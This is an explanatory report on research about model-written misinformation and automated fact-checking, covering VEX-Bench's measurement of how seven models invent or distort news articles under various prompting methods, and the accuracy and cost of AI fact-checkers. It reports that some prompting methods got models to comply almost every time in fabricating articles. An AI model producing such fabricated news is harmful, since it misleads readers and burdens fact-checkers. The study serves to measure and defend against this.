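Fact-checkers don't have time to check everything, so they first screen articles to decide which to check. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how hard model-written misinformation looks to check during this screening. They asked seven models to invent articles and to distort true ones, on 60 topics in areas such as health, politics and finance, using seven prompting methods. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 Flash. Some of the 5,880 attempts ended in refusals.

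Another model, GPT-5.2, rated the articles from 1 to 5 on five dimensions without checking any facts. Huang and colleagues had adjusted its instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human raters, and the agreement between the two was acceptable to good by the usual standards. The table shows the average ratings of invented articles, converted to a 100-point scale, for a plain request and for the prompting method with the highest overall score.

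| Dimension | Plain request | Highest-scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Contains specific claims that someone could prove false | 77.6 | 95.5 |
| Could cause harm if people believed it | 52.8 | 53.2 |
| Invokes respected institutions and experts | 51.5 | 81.1 |
| Looks like real journalism | 51.1 | 63.3 |
| Would take much effort to check | 54.9 | 55.4 |
| Average | 57.6 | 69.7 |

The overall VEX score multiplies this average by two rates:

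VEX = s · n · D

The VEX score multiplies the share of attempts that produced an article in the required format (s), the share that the model did not refuse (n), and the average rating (D). The plain request scored 0.421 × 0.319 × 57.6 = 7.7, and the strongest method scored 0.995 × 0.995 × 69.7 = 69.0. The second score is about nine times the first, although the average ratings differ only moderately. Most of the gap comes from how often the models complied, so the VEX score is a poor guide to how hard a single article is to check. The five separate ratings are more useful for that, and no method scored highest on all of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the riskiest model on average across the prompting methods.

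Huang and colleagues checked the facts with a single agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search. It extracted 10 to 20 claims from each article, along with every name and contact detail, and had to quote its evidence. If the agent called a claim "refuted" without a page that contradicted it, the software changed the verdict to "insufficient". This is a sensible precaution against treating missing evidence as proof that a claim is false. But web pages rarely state that a town had no housing crisis, so a false report of one in Dunmarrow would often be marked "insufficient" too.

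The agent found support for 10 to 53 percent of the claims in invented articles, depending on the prompting method. The range was 25 to 83 percent for distorted versions of true articles, compared with about 96 percent for the originals. The agent could therefore distinguish invented articles from genuine ones quite well on average, at least on widely reported topics. An article with one altered fact is harder to detect because nearly everything else in it is true.

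In the invented articles, 52 to 90 percent of the institutions were real, depending on the model, but only 5 to 36 percent of the people and 2 to 6 percent of the contact details were. Many of the made-up phone numbers combined Washington's area code, 202, with 555. A checker with little time should therefore start with the people and their phone numbers. In the Dunmarrow report, that means checking whether Ines Hallorby exists before checking the council.

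But an article with real names can still contain false claims. In one article by Grok about the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decision of March 2024, all nine names and contact details were real, yet the agent could support only one of five claims. The article reported a vote of 9 to 1, although its first sentence correctly described the vote as unanimous. Across the whole test, how authoritative an article looked was largely unrelated to how many of its claims had support.

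Writing an article cost 1.45 cents on average, and checking it cost 17.86 cents, about two thirds of which paid for web searches. The ratio of checking cost to writing cost ranged from 3.6 for Gemini's articles to 169 for Grok's, mainly because Grok's were cheap to produce. Someone who wants to overwhelm fact-checkers therefore has a cost advantage even when the checking is automatic.

### How accurate are automated checkers?

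Huang and colleagues did not measure how often their agent's verdicts were right. Other researchers have tested automated checkers against human verdicts.

Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, built a checker with instructions based on the news agency AFP's published guidelines. They tested it on 491 older claims with a fixed collection of pages, and on 199 newer ones with the open web, using only pages older than the claim. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, took claims from chatbots' answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media, and gave six models a long excerpt from the relevant page. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LiveFact*, used 4,392 claims about world news from November 2025 and varied the date of the evidence. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) covers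 a different task, answering factual questions about emerging news.

| Test | Task | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Judge older claims from a fixed collection | 76.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Judge newer claims from the open web | 62.9% |
| Niwa and colleagues | Judge claims with the relevant page supplied | 74.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Judge news claims three days after the headline | 82.1% |
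| *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* | Answer questions about emerging news | About 95% |

The best of these figures for verdicts on recent news is about 82 percent, by the Chinese model Qwen3-235B. The 95 percent for answering questions is consistent with this, because many pages give the winner of an election, whereas a false claim may have no page about it at all. At 82 percent per claim, a checker whose errors were independent would judge all seven claims in the Dunmarrow report correctly only about a quarter of the time. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

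Finding the right evidence is a large part of the problem. When Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues replaced the pages that automated checkers had found with the correct ones, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points (*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, 2026). Poor evidence can be worse than none. On climate claims from social media, simple programs that looked only at a claim's wording beat systems that searched for evidence. Those programs had probably learned quirks of the test, so their success is not a reason to trust wording.

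Better searching would not prevent every error, because the models in the study by Niwa and colleagues made many errors even when they had the relevant page. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on side remarks. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 77 percent of the side remarks correctly but only 67 percent of the central claims. For GPT-5.1 the gap was smaller, at 75 and 71 percent, and could be due to chance. This weakness matters for invented events because the central claim is that the event happened.

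People are more reliable than automated checkers but far more expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three professional annotators, while the VEX-Bench agent cost one or two cents per claim. The annotators still could not settle 29 percent of the claims from the pages they received.

Some published scores may also be too high. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that some claims published after the models' training cutoffs concerned older facts, which the models could have learned in training. *VeriTaS* (2026) presents a collection that grows by 1,000 fact-checked claims each quarter, and describes only the newest quarter as generally suitable for reliable testing.

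### Professional practice and the first hours

AFP's guidelines cover when to compare several independent sources and how to verify a quotation. Chen and colleagues found that giving a model these guidelines as written raised its accuracy by only about one point. Rewriting them as step-by-step instructions added another 3.6 points, mostly because the model then searched better.

One example shows why a quotation needs its own check. According to a rumour, Amy Coney Barrett told her US Supreme Court confirmation hearing that she needed no notes because, with seven children, she was used to stupid questions. A checker without the instructions found that she had held up a blank notepad, and accepted the whole story. With the instructions, it confirmed the notepad but found no source for the words, and correctly rejected the claim. The lack of a source was strong evidence here because the hearing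 was public and on video. The same strictness led the checker to make a mistake when it refused to accept that 52 percent of Nigeria's population lived in cities, because it could find only slightly different estimates for other years.

Professional methods take time, and records may not exist in the first hours after an event. Xu and colleagues measured how the evidence grows over days rather than hours. They designed about a third of their claims to be unanswerable. Of the other 2,919, human reviewers could settle 24 percent with evidence from three days before the headline, 96 percent with evidence up to the day of the headline, and over 99 percent three days later. These were leading world news stories, so a crisis in a small town would take much longer to document, if anyone documented it at all.

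The models often gave a verdict too early. With only the evidence from three days before the headline, "ambiguous" was the right answer for 84 percent of the claims. Always answering "ambiguous" would have been more accurate than any of the 18 models. Llama 3.3 70B was right only 24 percent of the time because it kept calling ambiguous claims real or fake. Full Fact, whose own trial found that chatbots made serious errors when checking facts, warns against relying on them for breaking news.

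In those hours, a fact-checker can honestly report only which sources have confirmed the event, which have denied it, and when. For a local event, the fastest useful source is often the office that would have had to deal with it. In Bridgeton, that was the police. Dunmarrow's housing office would know whether 1,140 families had asked it for help.
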